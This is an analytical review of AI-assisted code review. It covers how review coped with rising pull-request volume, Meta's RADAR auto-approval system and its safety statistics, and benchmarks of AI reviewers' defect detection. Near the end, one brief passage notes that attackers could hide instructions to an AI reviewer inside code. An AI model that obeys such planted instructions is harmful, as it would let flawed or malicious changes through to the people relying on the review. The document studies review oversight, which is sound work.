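where A is the AI's contribution and H is the people's. The exponent of −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25, and the equal weights are only for illustration. If both contributions start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the AI's contribution raises output by 21 per cent. Multiplying it by ten raises output by just 26 per cent, which is almost the most that any amount of AI could achieve while the human contribution stays the same.

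This doesn't show that code review in particular causes delays, because people also decide what to build, test it and choose when to release it, and any of those steps could delay a project. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that researchers expect better AI to ease these later steps too.

Woodruff points out that a firm can speed up review through smaller changes, better tests and tools that help a person understand a change, or it can approve more changes automatically and set a target for the time to merge. Approval times fall in both cases, so a manager couldn't tell from them which had happened. He worries that firms will strip out review because of the 341.4 per cent figure. The simulation gives them a reason to do so only if the faster review catches as many defects as the slower one did, because defects that get through will take up time later.

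### What reviewers said had helped

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 people at a large multinational software company where developers had wide access to AI. Most of the 24 were among the most active reviewers in two big repositories. The team then emailed a survey to 28,130 people who had recently commented on code and analysed 2,590 responses from July and August 2026, only about 9 per cent of the number emailed. People who found reviewing a strain may have been more likely to answer.

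Reviewers complained about the number and size of pull requests, and about authors who took too little responsibility for what their tools had written. When an author submits code without understanding it, the reviewer has to do the author's checking as well. Interviewees said this led to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews.

Of the 322 people who answered questions about changes in their reviewing work, 71 per cent agreed that it had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, while 14 per cent disagreed. More than half said they spent more effort checking that a change addressed the right problem. In interviews, some developers said they could do this because AI had already removed small errors.

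If reviewers have moved to design questions, they are now doing something that was rare in the comments Bacchelli and Bird sorted at Microsoft. But the new survey covers only what reviewers say they look for, and at Microsoft that differed from what they wrote.

Half of the respondents also agreed that code review had become less valuable for learning new approaches to coding, and 28 per cent disagreed. If people come to know the code by reviewing it, this could reduce future review capacity.

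Developers in the survey who used AI for review reported no less difficulty keeping up with the volume and pace of pull requests than those who didn't. This is the survey's most relevant result on whether machines can do the checking. Yet developers also said that AI review improved quality and speed. Both can be true, because finishing each review sooner doesn't help much if more changes arrive to fill the time. AI review may also help more than the comparison shows, since developers with the worst backlogs have the most reason to try it and may have started out further behind. Newman and her colleagues can't separate these explanations because they compared developers at a single moment and had no measurements from before adoption.

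They also asked which strategies had helped. Respondents ranked only the ones they had used themselves, and a statistical model combined these partial rankings. Three kinds of strategy stood out:

- **Support from the organisation.** This means giving review the resources it needs and improving the conditions for it, for example by writing down knowledge that only experienced staff have, so that AI tools can use it.
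- **Moving work to the author.** Before asking a colleague to look, the author puts the change through an earlier check. Newman and colleagues recommend that firms require authors to work through an AI review before they submit anything.
- **Choosing what to read closely.** Reviewers spend their attention on the parts of a change that matter most and leave the rest to tools or a quick look.

Moving work to the author fits the older evidence from Cisco about authors who annotated their changes. The company with the mandate replaced many human reviews with automated review, but here the AI's comments go to the author, so the reviewer receives a change that has already improved. That should mean less rework.

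These rankings are opinions, though, and the survey did not measure whether teams that used a strategy had shorter queues or fewer defects. Respondents ranked only strategies they had tried, and some may have adopted a practice because they already liked it.

### Why one company read less and others took longer

The two results may not conflict. At the company with the mandate, the average number of human comments per pull request rose after the mandate, even as the share of pull requests with a reviewer's written comment fell. Long discussions of a few changes can raise the average while most changes receive no comment. AI-authored changes there also took longer to review. Judged only by its average number of comments and average time in review, that company would look much like the typical firm Woodruff describes in Chen and Stratton's data. To find out whether review also weakened at the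 655 firms, one would need the share of their changes that nobody read or commented on.

A survey of 377 people in the United States and Europe by the publication LeadDev suggests that review can be both slow and shallow. Inc. Russia reports that 82 per cent said staff still checked most or all AI-written code by hand. But 58 per cent said they understood the general idea of the code but not all the details, and another 11 per cent mainly checked that it ran and passed its tests. While 38 per cent said review had slowed since their firm adopted AI, 25 per cent said it had got faster.

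Some of the difference is probably real, most likely because the increases differed so much in size. Adopting agents raised pull requests by about 36 per cent at the average firm, and review labour grew by slightly more. A manager can get that much extra review by asking developers to spend some of their coding time on it. At the company with the mandate, volume more than tripled. It would have needed about twice as many reviewers as it had by the end to give each change the same attention as before, and they would have had to know the code.

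The comparison is inexact because the 36 per cent is an estimate of what agents added, whereas the tripling also includes other changes, such as growth in the number of developers. Still, if scale is the explanation, firms that now respond with slower review will start to leave changes unread as their agents produce more. Comparing the firms in Chen and Stratton's data where output grew most with those where it grew least could test this.

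Incentives may have contributed too. The company had told its engineers that success meant more merged pull requests, and a reviewer could help a colleague reach that target sooner by approving without comment instead of asking for changes. The researchers checked whether developers were gaming the target, for example by splitting their work into smaller pieces, and found that they weren't. But reviewers could have responded to the same pressure by reading less, which would not show up as gaming in the number or size of pull requests. Automated review overtook human review soon after the mandate, which fits this account. However, Claude Code arrived at almost the same time, and there was no similar company without a target to compare with.

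Selection affects both studies. The company with the mandate was enthusiastic about AI, had unlimited tool budgets and kept much of its code in new repositories, so the researchers treat their productivity estimates as an upper bound for the industry. The 655 firms all used software to monitor their engineers, and Woodruff suspects they are more disciplined than most. If so, the typical firm may review code less carefully. But a firm that watches its approval times every week has a reason to cut them, which would make the slowdown in this group more surprising.

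These studies don't settle which response is better, because neither found a clear change in quality. Reverts stayed flat at the company where people read a smaller share of the code, and bug reports stayed flat at the others, where people spent more time on review. When Jellyfish announced a preliminary version of Chen and Stratton's paper, it said that code quality "doesn't seem to be suffering". Jellyfish sells to firms that are adopting these tools, but the later version's result for bug reports is consistent with that claim.

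Automated reviewers may have made up for the missing human ones at the first company, or human review may never have prevented many of the failures that lead to reverts. It is at least as plausible that both measures are too coarse to detect a moderate change in quality. Researchers who counted defects after release also struggled to detect an effect of review. Bug reports also depend on somebody using the software and complaining, and Demirer and his co-authors found that total use of apps hadn't risen with the number of new ones. Chen and Stratton have no data on outages, although one of the 21 engineers they interviewed mentioned some that AI-written changes had caused. That engineer's company now requires a senior colleague to approve all AI-generated code.

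Most firms lack the data to find out for themselves. In the LeadDev survey, 30 per cent of respondents said their companies tracked how many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) their AI tools used. Only 22 per cent said their companies tracked defects found after release.

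## Meta's automatic approval of low-risk changes

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, deals with its code review backlog by identifying changes that don't need human review. Its system, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), approves and merges a change if it passes every check in a series, and otherwise refers it to a person. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga et al., 2026), written entirely by Meta employees, describes how RADAR works and how it has performed.

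Over one year, the average change merged by a person grew by 105.9 per cent in significant lines, and changes per developer rose by 51 per cent. If both figures apply to the same changes, the average developer was producing about 3.1 times as many significant lines as a year earlier (2.059 × 1.51). Adams and colleagues attribute more than 80 per cent of the growth in changes to AI agents. Reviewers got to a smaller share of changes within 24 hours, and some large groups had thousands waiting for review.

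### One change's route through RADAR

Developers at Meta can use a tool called RACER to hand routine work, such as deleting code that no program uses any more, to an AI agent. The agent follows a "runbook", a stored prompt for one type of task. RACER was merging about 3,000 changes a week at the time of the study.

RADAR first sorts the change by author and source. Programs that always make the same edit, such as renaming a function everywhere, get the lightest checks. Engineers approve the program once, and its changes then skip the risk score and the AI reviewer. A language model may write something different each time, so RADAR checks each of its changes. A RACER runbook also needs a clean record before any of its changes qualify.

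RADAR next applies fixed exclusions, however harmless a change looks. It does not merge changes to open-source code, code that requires additional reviews, or code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law on companies' financial reporting. It also rejects runbooks with certain words in their names, such as "test", so that agents don't alter the testing system without human oversight.

If no exclusion applies, the change needs a low enough Diff Risk Score, a machine-learned estimate of how likely it is to cause a production incident (a serious fault in a running service). Meta sets the cut-off as a percentile. At P20, only the lowest-scoring 20 per cent of changes qualify, and at P50 the lowest-scoring half do. Most runbooks use P20, while those with strong safety records use P50. These percentiles don't correspond to a fixed level of risk. If agents began to write worse code overall,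 and Meta ranked it against other recent changes, half of it would still qualify at P50.

A language model then reads the code. It has to place every part of the change in a category that Meta has defined as safe, such as removing dead code or adding tests, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. A single risk signal, such as a logic error or a security hole, disqualifies the change. The model rates its own confidence, and Adams and colleagues don't report how often changes rated 8 are safe.

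The remaining checks are deterministic, so the same change always gets the same result. RACER runs some of them before it submits a change and tries again if the code doesn't build or fails its tests. If a change fails at any stage, it goes to a human reviewer. Otherwise, it merges after a set delay, during which a person can still reject it.

Code by human authors has a stricter default of P5. The author must have a suitable role and be on an on-call rota. If the change passes the first set of checks, the author can merge it immediately and a colleague reviews it afterwards. If it also passes a stricter second set, nobody has to review it, although the author can still ask for a human review.

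### How a runbook earns automatic approval

RADAR assesses a runbook by its record over the last 60 days. In that time, the runbook's changes must have caused no incidents, and people must have reverted and rejected few of them. The runbook must also have had a minimum number of changes merged, but Adams and colleagues don't give that number.

That number matters because incidents are rare. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) used data from one part of Meta in which 305 of 181,052 changes (0.17 per cent) caused an incident. A runbook that merges ten changes a day will merge 600 in 60 days. If its changes were only as safe as that average, it would still have a 36 per cent chance of causing no incidents (0.9983⁶⁰⁰). If a runbook merged 2,000 changes a day, 60 days without an incident would be strong evidence that its changes were safer than average.

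Only 59 per cent of RACER's changes merged without human revisions, so a runbook could also qualify for automatic approval partly because reviewers corrected its work. Those reviewers would then stop reading its changes. The limit on rejections only partly guards against this, because a reviewer can ask for a correction without rejecting the change.

Meta also caps each runbook at between 10 and 2,000 changes a day, depending on its record. The cap limits how far a fault can spread before somebody notices, but at the highest setting, a runbook that goes wrong on a Friday evening could merge 4,000 bad changes by Sunday evening. Staff can suspend automatic approval for a source that causes an incident, or block a runbook permanently.

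### What the risk score learned from

Meta first used the risk score to relax its code freezes, the periods around events such as holiday shopping when it holds back changes to avoid faults. Before it had a risk model, Meta relied for a time on a list of files that experts considered too important to touch. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) compared that list, using past changes, with a learned model that scored each change. The list would have stopped 27.3 per cent of all changes and 38 per cent of those that caused incidents. Set to stop the same number of changes, the model would have stopped 60.8 per cent of those that caused incidents. The list did worse partly because it treated a new comment in an important file the same as a rewrite of that file.

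Meta used the model in its winter 2023 freeze and held back only 16 per cent of changes. Developers merged 42 per cent more changes than in the previous year's freeze, and incidents fell by 52 per cent. Meta (2025) also reports that during a 2024 event it merged more than 10,000 changes that would otherwise have been frozen, with "minimal production impact", but it gives no count of incidents. The winter result compares one year with another, so other improvements at Meta may have contributed.

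Abreu and colleagues later trained a language model on past changes, each labelled 1 if it had caused an incident and 0 if it hadn't. A new change's risk score is the probability the model assigns to the label 1. They compared this model with the simpler statistical model then in use, on changes from July to October 2023 that neither had been trained on.

| Riskiest changes, by score | Share of incidents they caused: older model | Share of incidents they caused: language model |
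|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% |
| Top 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% |
| Top 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% |

If people read only the half of changes that the language model ranks as riskier, they see 88.5 per cent of the ones that would cause incidents, compared with about 50 per cent if they read a random half. This is the main argument for allocating human review by risk. The half ranked as less risky, which people would not read, would still contain 35 of the 305 harmful changes.

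The score can underestimate how risky a change would be without human review. Meta's developers routinely reviewed one another's code during the period the data cover, so the model predicts which changes cause incidents after a person has checked them. If reviewers are very good at spotting errors in database settings, for example, few changes to those settings will have caused incidents. The model will score such changes as safe, and RADAR may then approve them without the human review that kept them safe. The AI reviewer might catch the errors instead, but the score can't distinguish changes that were harmless when written from those that reviewers fixed. Retraining the model on unreviewed changes would correct this, but only after some of them had caused incidents.

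The training data also end in May 2023, before coding agents came into use. Abreu and colleagues warned that the model might get worse over time and need retraining.

### The reported results and the selection problem

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes, up to about 25,000 a day, and merged 331,720 of them. The changes it reviewed were reverted at one third the rate of other changes and caused incidents at one fiftieth the rate. Adams and colleagues give these ratios but not the number of reverts or incidents in either group.

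They also calculate the rates "out of RADAR reviewed diffs", which could include the 203,570 changes that RADAR didn't merge. Some of those may have been abandoned before merging, so they couldn't have caused incidents. If all the incidents and reverts came from changes that RADAR merged itself, those changes would have about one thirty-first the incident rate of other changes and just over half the revert rate.

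The more serious problem is that RADAR picks safe changes in the first place. Adams and colleagues illustrate the risk score with a cut-off that flags 10 per cent of changes and catches 60 per cent of those that cause incidents. If 10 out of 10,000 changes cause incidents, the 1,000 flagged changes include six of them, a rate of 0.6 per cent, and the other 9,000 include four, a rate of 0.044 per cent. The flagged changes are about 13 times as likely to cause an incident before any reviewer has acted.

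In the test by Abreu and colleagues, the riskier half of the changes caused 7.7 times as many incidents as the safer half. That is much smaller than the fiftyfold gap, but RADAR also selects changes in other ways. Its AI reviewer favours changes to comments and formatting, which are very unlikely to cause an incident whoever approves them, and RADAR excludes sensitive code, which stays in the comparison group. Selection could plausibly account for the whole gap. The much smaller gap in reverts fits this explanation, because Meta trained the score mainly to predict incidents, so sorting by it should reduce incidents more than reverts.

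RADAR could even have made low-risk changes less safe and still produced the published ratio. Suppose low-risk changes cause two incidents per 100,000 when people review them and four when RADAR does, while all other changes cause 200. RADAR's incident rate would then be one fiftieth of the rate for other changes, but it would have doubled incidents among the changes it took over.

According to a footnote, experts at Meta examined every incident, and "none were deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer". The wording is unclear, but it probably means the experts thought a human reviewer would have missed the fault each time. If so, this is the paper's best evidence that automation didn't let through faults that people would have caught, though it depends on experts guessing afterwards what a colleague would have noticed.

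### The relaxed threshold and the impossible percentage

Meta relaxed one of its cut-offs from P25 to P50, so that the safest half of changes qualified instead of the safest quarter. Afterwards, RADAR approved 60.31 per cent of eligible changes. Adams and colleagues say this increased automation without making the code less safe, but they don't give the earlier approval rate. Their safety ratios cover the whole rollout, so we can't tell from them whether incidents became more common after Meta relaxed the cut-off.

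If the score ranks changes correctly, those between P25 and P50 are riskier than those below P25. Doubling the pool to include them should more than double the incidents expected from it, unless RADAR's other checks stop the extra ones. This may still be worthwhile if reviewers use the time they save to catch worse faults elsewhere. To find out, Meta would have to report incidents separately for changes in that range.

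The paper also claims that RADAR reduces the median time to close a change by "over 330%", but a time can't fall by more than 100 per cent. If the authors meant that human-reviewed changes took 330 per cent longer, the reduction is about 77 per cent (1 − 1/4.3). If they meant 3.3 times as long, it is about 70 per cent. They don't give either median, so the paper supports only the claim that changes closed faster with RADAR. They also report a 35 per cent fall in the time that changes spend waiting for and undergoing review. Both figures have the selection problem, since people would probably also have approved these simple changes faster than average.

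### A comparison that would settle it

Meta could test whether RADAR matches human review by also sending a random half of the changes RADAR approves to human reviewers, then comparing incidents in the two halves. If a reviewer stops a faulty change, Meta should still count it as a change that caused no incident, because stopping faulty changes is the benefit of review.

The trial would have to be very large. If RADAR's incident rate is one fiftieth of 0.17 per cent, its changes cause about 3.4 incidents per 100,000. Each half of the trial would need about 700,000 changes to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a twofold difference. Meta could collect that many in roughly three months at RADAR's peak volume, but people would have to read about 7,500 changes a day, which is the work RADAR is supposed to save. A smaller trial could compare reverts and later bug fixes, which are more common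 than incidents. Reviewers could also read a random sample of the changes RADAR has merged and record the defects they find.

Meta has also run a randomised trial of extra review for its riskiest changes. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues took 15,794 changes from the riskiest 5 per cent and randomly assigned an extra reviewer to about half of them. Developers in that half also saw a warning if they tried to merge without approval from a recommended reviewer, though they could dismiss it by giving a reason. Comments rose by 6 per cent and developers abandoned 13 per cent more changes, while the time from submission to merge rose by only 0.45 per cent.

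These results suggest that directing people to risky code makes reviews more thorough, but the time reviewers actively spent on each change rose by only about 1 per cent, despite the extra reviewer. The proportion of changes whose final version fell below the high-risk cut-off rose by 9.56 per cent, but code authors may have learned to lower the score without making the code safer. Paraspatki and colleagues didn't report whether the changes caused fewer incidents.

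### Fewer incidents per change, but more incidents

The number of incidents can grow even when the rate per change is low. Cornelißen (2026), in *220 Prozent mehr Code, 36 Prozent mehr Features*, cites figures from Reuters' *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), which drew on internal Meta documents. In a year, code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure rose by 220 per cent, while changes that reached users as new or better features rose by 36 per cent. Major technical and security incidents rose by 40 per cent, and the time staff spent fixing them rose by 70 per cent. Meta didn't comment on these figures, according to Veja's *Zuckerberg planejou substituir equipes da Meta por IA, mas projeto fracassou*.

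If the first and third figures described the same code, incidents per change would have fallen by more than half (1.4 / 3.2 = 0.44), even though the number of incidents rose. A company can lower its incidents per change just by merging many trivial changes. The figures don't show how many incidents came from changes that RADAR approved, so they are not evidence that RADAR caused the increase in incidents.

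Vercel's *58 percent of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes an approach like Meta's, in which people read only the changes that need human judgement. By contrast, The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports that, after a series of outages, Amazon now requires a senior engineer to approve every AI-assisted change by a junior or mid-level colleague. This rule is simple to apply, but senior engineers have to approve minor changes, such as corrected spelling mistakes, as well as major ones, such as a rewritten payment system.

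Meta's thresholds might not suit another company. In *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026), a study of Amazon's Prime Video, about 5 per cent of changes to the live service led to a formal incident report. That is about thirty times the rate in the Meta data, although the two companies may define an incident differently. At a company with such a high rate, even the safest half of changes could be too risky to merge without someone reading them.

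### Which parts are fixed, and who changes them

RADAR combines static rules with two learned models.

| Part of RADAR | Fixed or learned | How it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded code and blocked runbooks | Fixed rules | Staff edit the lists |
| Clean 60-day record | Fixed rule applied to recent results | A runbook gains or loses approval as its record changes |
| Percentile cut-offs | Fixed numbers | Each division of Meta can set its own |
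| Daily caps | Fixed numbers | Staff raise them for runbooks with good records |
| Diff Risk Score | Learned | Engineers retrain the model |
| AI reviewer | Learned, with fixed categories and a fixed pass mark | Engineers replace the model or edit the categories |

The text of the 60-day rule is fixed, but its outcome depends on what happened earlier, so a runbook that causes an incident today can lose its approval without anyone rewriting the rule. This addresses part of Rohde's complaint that fixed rules can't keep up with a changing system. But the rule covers only harm that someone has noticed and traced to the runbook.

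People still decide how much risk to accept, mainly by setting the percentile cut-offs. One division has set its cut-offs so loosely that automated changes effectively skip the risk score and depend on the AI reviewer. The divisions with the longest review queues would gain the most from doing the same.

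## How many defects AI reviewers find

At Meta, an AI reviewer is one of several checks and can help approve only changes that already look low-risk. Monperrus would give AI reviewers nearly all of the work. His June 2026 paper argues that agents can serve every purpose of code review, that human review of agent-written code gives false assurance, and that mandatory human review is no longer worthwhile. He ran no experiment of his own, but several research teams have measured how many known defects AI reviewers find.

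### Monperrus's three claims

In support of the first claim, Monperrus argues that agents do each job of review at least as well as people, for less money. Those jobs are finding defects, enforcing style, spreading knowledge and keeping the team aware of changes. A person usually reads only the changed lines, whereas an agent can also read the full file, the tests and the history without tiring. It can also explain in writing every change it approves.

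The second claim is about the usual arrangement, in which an agent writes code and a person must approve it. A language model can produce hundreds of plausible lines with errors that nobody will notice without running the tests or tracing data through the program. Monperrus says people therefore approve the code because it looks right and passes the tests.

Monperrus's third claim is that the costs of human review already exceed its benefits for most changes. He cites a study of Google according to which developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15 per cent of their working hours on review. As agents improve, human reviewers find fewer defects that an agent would miss, but their time costs as much as before.

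Much of his evidence is about agents repairing software rather than reviewing it. On SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents repair reported faults in Python projects, scores rose from under 2 per cent to over 70 per cent in about two years. But those agents start with a description of the fault, which a reviewer does not have. The studies he cites on the quality of AI review date from 2022 and 2023. For the third claim, he does not estimate how many defects agents miss that people would have caught.

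Newer research offers some support for the second claim. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) cites studies in which people judged code by whether it was readable, seemed plausible or passed tests, instead of whether it was correct. It also warns that studies of AI-written pull requests often reach opposite conclusions from the same dataset.

### What the benchmarks found

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces CRBugBench, a test made of 1,000 bugs from the histories of 98 open-source projects. Reviewers caught about half of these bugs before a merge. The rest were reported and fixed later, and the researchers traced them back to the pull requests that introduced them. Each agent received the project as it stood at the time and wrote a ranked list of findings, without being told that the change contained a bug. Three language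 models then judged whether any finding matched the known bug. The researchers checked 40 bugs by hand and considered 37 of them real and detectable.

In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers only on security flaws. Their benchmark, SecPRBench, contains 265 changes to projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. In most cases, they confirmed the flaw by running the same attack on the code before the change, after the change and after the repair. A model got credit only if it explained the cause of the flaw.

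In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) turned bugs from SWE-bench into review tasks. They mostly tested older models, which received the code change but had no tools for searching the project or running code. They also tested Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google.

| Test | Known defects | Reviewer | Share found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRBugBench | 1,000 bugs | Claude Opus 5, the best of ten models | 71.9% in its first five findings | Not measured |
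| SecPRBench | 265 vulnerabilities | Eight models, with Grok 4.6 the best | 32.5% to 78.1% | Not measured |
| CR-Bench | 174 bugs | GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, the best models | About 33% | Measured only as the share of useful comments |
| CR-Bench | The same 174 bugs | Gemini Code Assist | 8.1% | 22% of comments not useful |

The differences are probably due largely to the models and the tools they had. On CRBugBench, Claude Opus 4.6, which is about five months older than Opus 5, found only 47.7 per cent of the defects. Pereira and her colleagues' result is therefore a poor guide to current agents.

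Monperrus's point about cost is well supported. On CRBugBench, Opus 5 took about ten minutes and cost $2.97 per review. At Cisco's rate of 400 lines an hour, a person would need about 28 minutes just to read the median change of 189 lines.

The agents did worse on company code, which matters more for most firms. Yang, He and colleagues built 800 further tasks from two large repositories at one company, and the share of bugs found fell by up to 25.5 per cent. In the company's code, 22.8 per cent of bugs were visible from the changed lines alone, compared with 46.1 per cent in the open-source projects, but this difference accounted for only a fifth of the gap. The models may also have seen some of the open-source projects, and their later fixes, in training. Most of these researchers work at Microsoft, which sells Copilot, the tool the agents ran in, but they don't recommend full automation.

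When AI reviewers missed a defect, they had usually looked in the right file. In CRBugBench, 95.6 per cent of runs opened the file with the bug, 80.2 per cent reported something about that file, and 56.2 per cent identified the bug. In SecPRBench, in 68 per cent of misses, the agent flagged a file that contained the flaw but gave the wrong explanation. A human reviewer who followed up such a comment might still find the real flaw, but in a fully automated process, a coding agent might fix only the problem the comment describes.

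### Bugs that people caught and agents missed

To know what would happen if agents replaced human reviewers, we need to know whether agents find the same bugs as people. On CRBugBench, Opus 5 found 79.6 per cent of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2 per cent of those they had let through. Here is what that implies for two teams whose code contains 100 bugs each:

| | Team whose reviewers catch 50 | Team whose reviewers catch 80 |
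|---|---|---|
| Bugs that escape human review | 50 | 20 |
| Bugs people caught that the agent misses | 10 | 16 |
| Bugs people missed that the agent also misses | 18 | 7 |
| Bugs that escape the agent | 28 | 23 |

The agent does better than human reviewers if they catch fewer than about 76 of every 100 bugs. Fagan's inspections caught more than that on one small program, but the studies of lighter review don't give a catch rate. An agent may well let through fewer bugs than the reviewers of a typical open-source project. This supports Monperrus, although the calculation covers only bugs that somebody eventually noticed and assumes that somebody acts on the agent's findings. On company code, the agent would outperform only weaker human reviewers.

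The number of defects that get through review also depends on how many the code contains. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) cites a study by CodeRabbit, which sells AI review, that found about 1.7 times as many issues in AI-assisted changes as in human-written ones. If that figure is right, a reviewer who misses 30 per cent of the defects in AI-assisted code lets through about as many per change as one who misses half of those in human-written code (1.7 × 0.3 = 0.51).

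Yang, He and colleagues report that people alone caught 50 per cent of the bugs in CRBugBench, and that people and the best agent together caught 82.1 per cent. The 50 per cent does not measure how good people are at review, because the researchers drew half the bugs from human review comments. The 82.1 per cent is that half plus the 64.2 per cent of the other half that the agent caught. Adding the two figures assumes that people who see the agent's findings will still catch everything they would have caught alone.

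Yang, He and colleagues cite a controlled study in which AI reviews redirected expert developers' attention. The developers found a larger number of minor issues but not of serious ones, and they didn't save time.

### False alarms and comments that developers act on

A reviewer could find every bug by flagging every line, so the share of bugs found means little without the number of false alarms. On CRBugBench, Opus 5 wrote about six findings per change. At most one needed to match the known bug, and the researchers didn't establish how many of the others were real defects.

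In SecPRBench, Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed versions of the changes in which the known flaw had been repaired, and it still reported problems in 85.3 per cent of them. Some of those findings may have been real, but the result suggests that a company couldn't require a review with no findings before merging, because that would block most changes.

Blocking changes only for serious findings may not help much, because AI reviewers also rate many incorrect findings as serious. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts. When models reviewed another model's work, they rated 70.0 per cent of their correct findings and 54.7 per cent of their incorrect ones as major or critical. Song counted any finding that didn't match a planted error as incorrect, so some of those may have been real errors.

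In *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025), adding a second step in which a model filtered the review comments cut one measure of the false-alarm rate from 88 to 75 per cent, but also cut the share of important bugs found from 31 to 20 per cent. Those models are now old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current agents. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models frequently misjudged correct code as failing its requirements.

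AI reviewers can also make correct comments that miss the bugs that matter. LLM judges rated 78.0 per cent of Gemini Code Assist's comments useful, but the tool found only 8.1 per cent of the known bugs. *PROBE* (2026) had ten models search whole projects for bugs, a harder task than reviewing one change. The best configuration found 20.8 per cent of the bugs that maintainers later fixed. In every configuration, at most 8.1 per cent of the reports matched one of those bugs, although most of the reported bugs were real.

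Field studies often measure how developers responded to an AI reviewer's comments. At Beko, an appliance maker, developers resolved 73.8 per cent of automated comments, according to *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026). But a comment counts as "resolved" when its discussion is closed, whether or not anyone fixed the code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) points out that even a later edit to the same line isn't proof of a fix, because the developer may have changed it for another reason. The share of comments acted on also leaves out every bug the reviewer missed.

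Osmani cites GitHub's own count of more than 60 million code reviews by its Copilot tool. This count measures use, not accuracy.

### When the author and the reviewer miss the same defects

A reviewer is most useful if it catches what the author missed. Suppose that there are 1,000 possible defects in a program and that the author misses 10 per cent of them, so 100 reach the reviewer. The share that escapes both is

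share escaping = (share the author misses) × (share of those that the reviewer also misses)

If the author misses 100 of 1,000 defects and the reviewer misses 10 per cent of defects independently of the author, 10 defects escape both, or 1 per cent of the total (0.1 × 0.1). If the reviewer tends to miss the same defects as the author and overlooks half of those 100, 50 escape, or 5 per cent (0.1 × 0.5).

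A standard accuracy test might not detect this. A reviewer could miss 50 of the 100 defects that the author missed and 50 of the 900 that the author caught, and still score 90 per cent on a test of all 1,000.

There is good evidence that AI reviewers miss many of the same defects. All eight models in SecPRBench missed the same 23 vulnerabilities, whereas about 0.05 would be expected if their errors were independent. The models may share blind spots because of how they were built, or some flaws may be hard for any reviewer, including a person. Yang, Yang and colleagues add that strict marking criteria or errors by the judging model could also have produced the pattern.

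Combining models still helped. The three that found the most vulnerabilities together found 89.8 per cent, compared with 78.1 per cent for the best one alone. But three attempts by the same model might also find more than one attempt. Yang, He and colleagues made that comparison:

| Reviewers on CRBugBench | Bugs people caught | Bugs people missed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 sol, one review | 65.6% | 49.0% |
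| GPT-5.6 sol, three reviews combined | 68.0% | 53.6% |
| Three different models, one review each, combined | 66.8% | 52.8% |

Reviews by three different models did no better than three reviews by one model, and either combination cost more than three times as much as a single review. This weakens the case for Monperrus's proposal to reduce blind spots by requiring several agents to agree. However, in each case another agent merged the three lists of findings, and it may have discarded findings that only one model made.

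Song found that two reviews caught more errors when one came from a different model than the writer. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the material, and two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7 per cent of the planted errors. One review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7 per cent. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, and the difference was not significant, so GPT-5.4 may just have been the better reviewer.

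This evidence is weak for other reasons too. Song worked alone and couldn't verify the records of the same-model reviews. The scoring program also checked findings against Korean keywords, although 20 of the 30 same-model reviews in the first run were in English, so it may have scored those reviews too low.

None of these experiments directly tests whether a model overlooks its own mistakes. CRBugBench and SecPRBench use changes from project histories, not code written by the models under test. Song's material came from one of the reviewing models, but that model had inserted the errors deliberately. A better test would collect unintentional bugs from code written by a known model and compare how often that model and another, equally accurate model find them.

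Using a different model also can't remove errors that come from the material under review. In one CRBugBench task, every model accepted a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request's description both said it worked as intended. If an agent misunderstands a task and writes both the code and the description, an AI reviewer from any company may accept the mistaken description.

An attacker could exploit this by hiding instructions to the AI reviewer in the code. Monperrus accepts that no defence fully solves this problem and that it doesn't affect human reviewers.

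### Intent, accountability and understanding

Some objections would remain even if agents found every bug. A reviewer may need to know why a team wants a change, and that reason may not be in the code. Monperrus would have people review changes whose correctness depends on requirements that agents haven't received. This works only if somebody notices that a requirement is missing. He wants reviewing agents to abstain when they are uncertain, but a missing requirement won't necessarily make an agent uncertain.

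He replies that pull requests are the wrong place to judge whether a change fits the system's long-term design. He says teams should use design documents and separate architecture reviews, since human reviewers mostly comment on smaller matters anyway. That is a reasonable answer for teams that hold those reviews. But in Newman and colleagues' survey, more developers agreed than disagreed that authors now discuss designs with them less before submitting code. Some interviewees said their teams reviewed the design and the code together, so those teams would lose their design review if they stopped human code review.

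Another objection to AI review is that a software agent can't take responsibility when a change it approved harms someone. Monperrus says that organisations can govern AI review as they govern other automated checks, and that a named person should approve regulated code where the law requires it. Newman and her colleagues cite stricter guidelines from Debian, which maintains an operating system, and OWASP, a software security organisation, that require human review of every pull request. The software company StrongDM, by contrast, instructs its agents that people must not review code.

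A named approver who hasn't read the code gives the company someone to blame but doesn't catch any defects. Yet people may read more carefully when they know they will have to answer for the result. A company could instead hold the developer who submitted the agent's code responsible, without requiring a second person to approve it, but this would lose the mutual obligation between colleagues. Newman and her colleagues cite research by Alami and others that found AI review weakened a team's collective accountability, partly because an AI reviewer and a developer don't owe each other anything.

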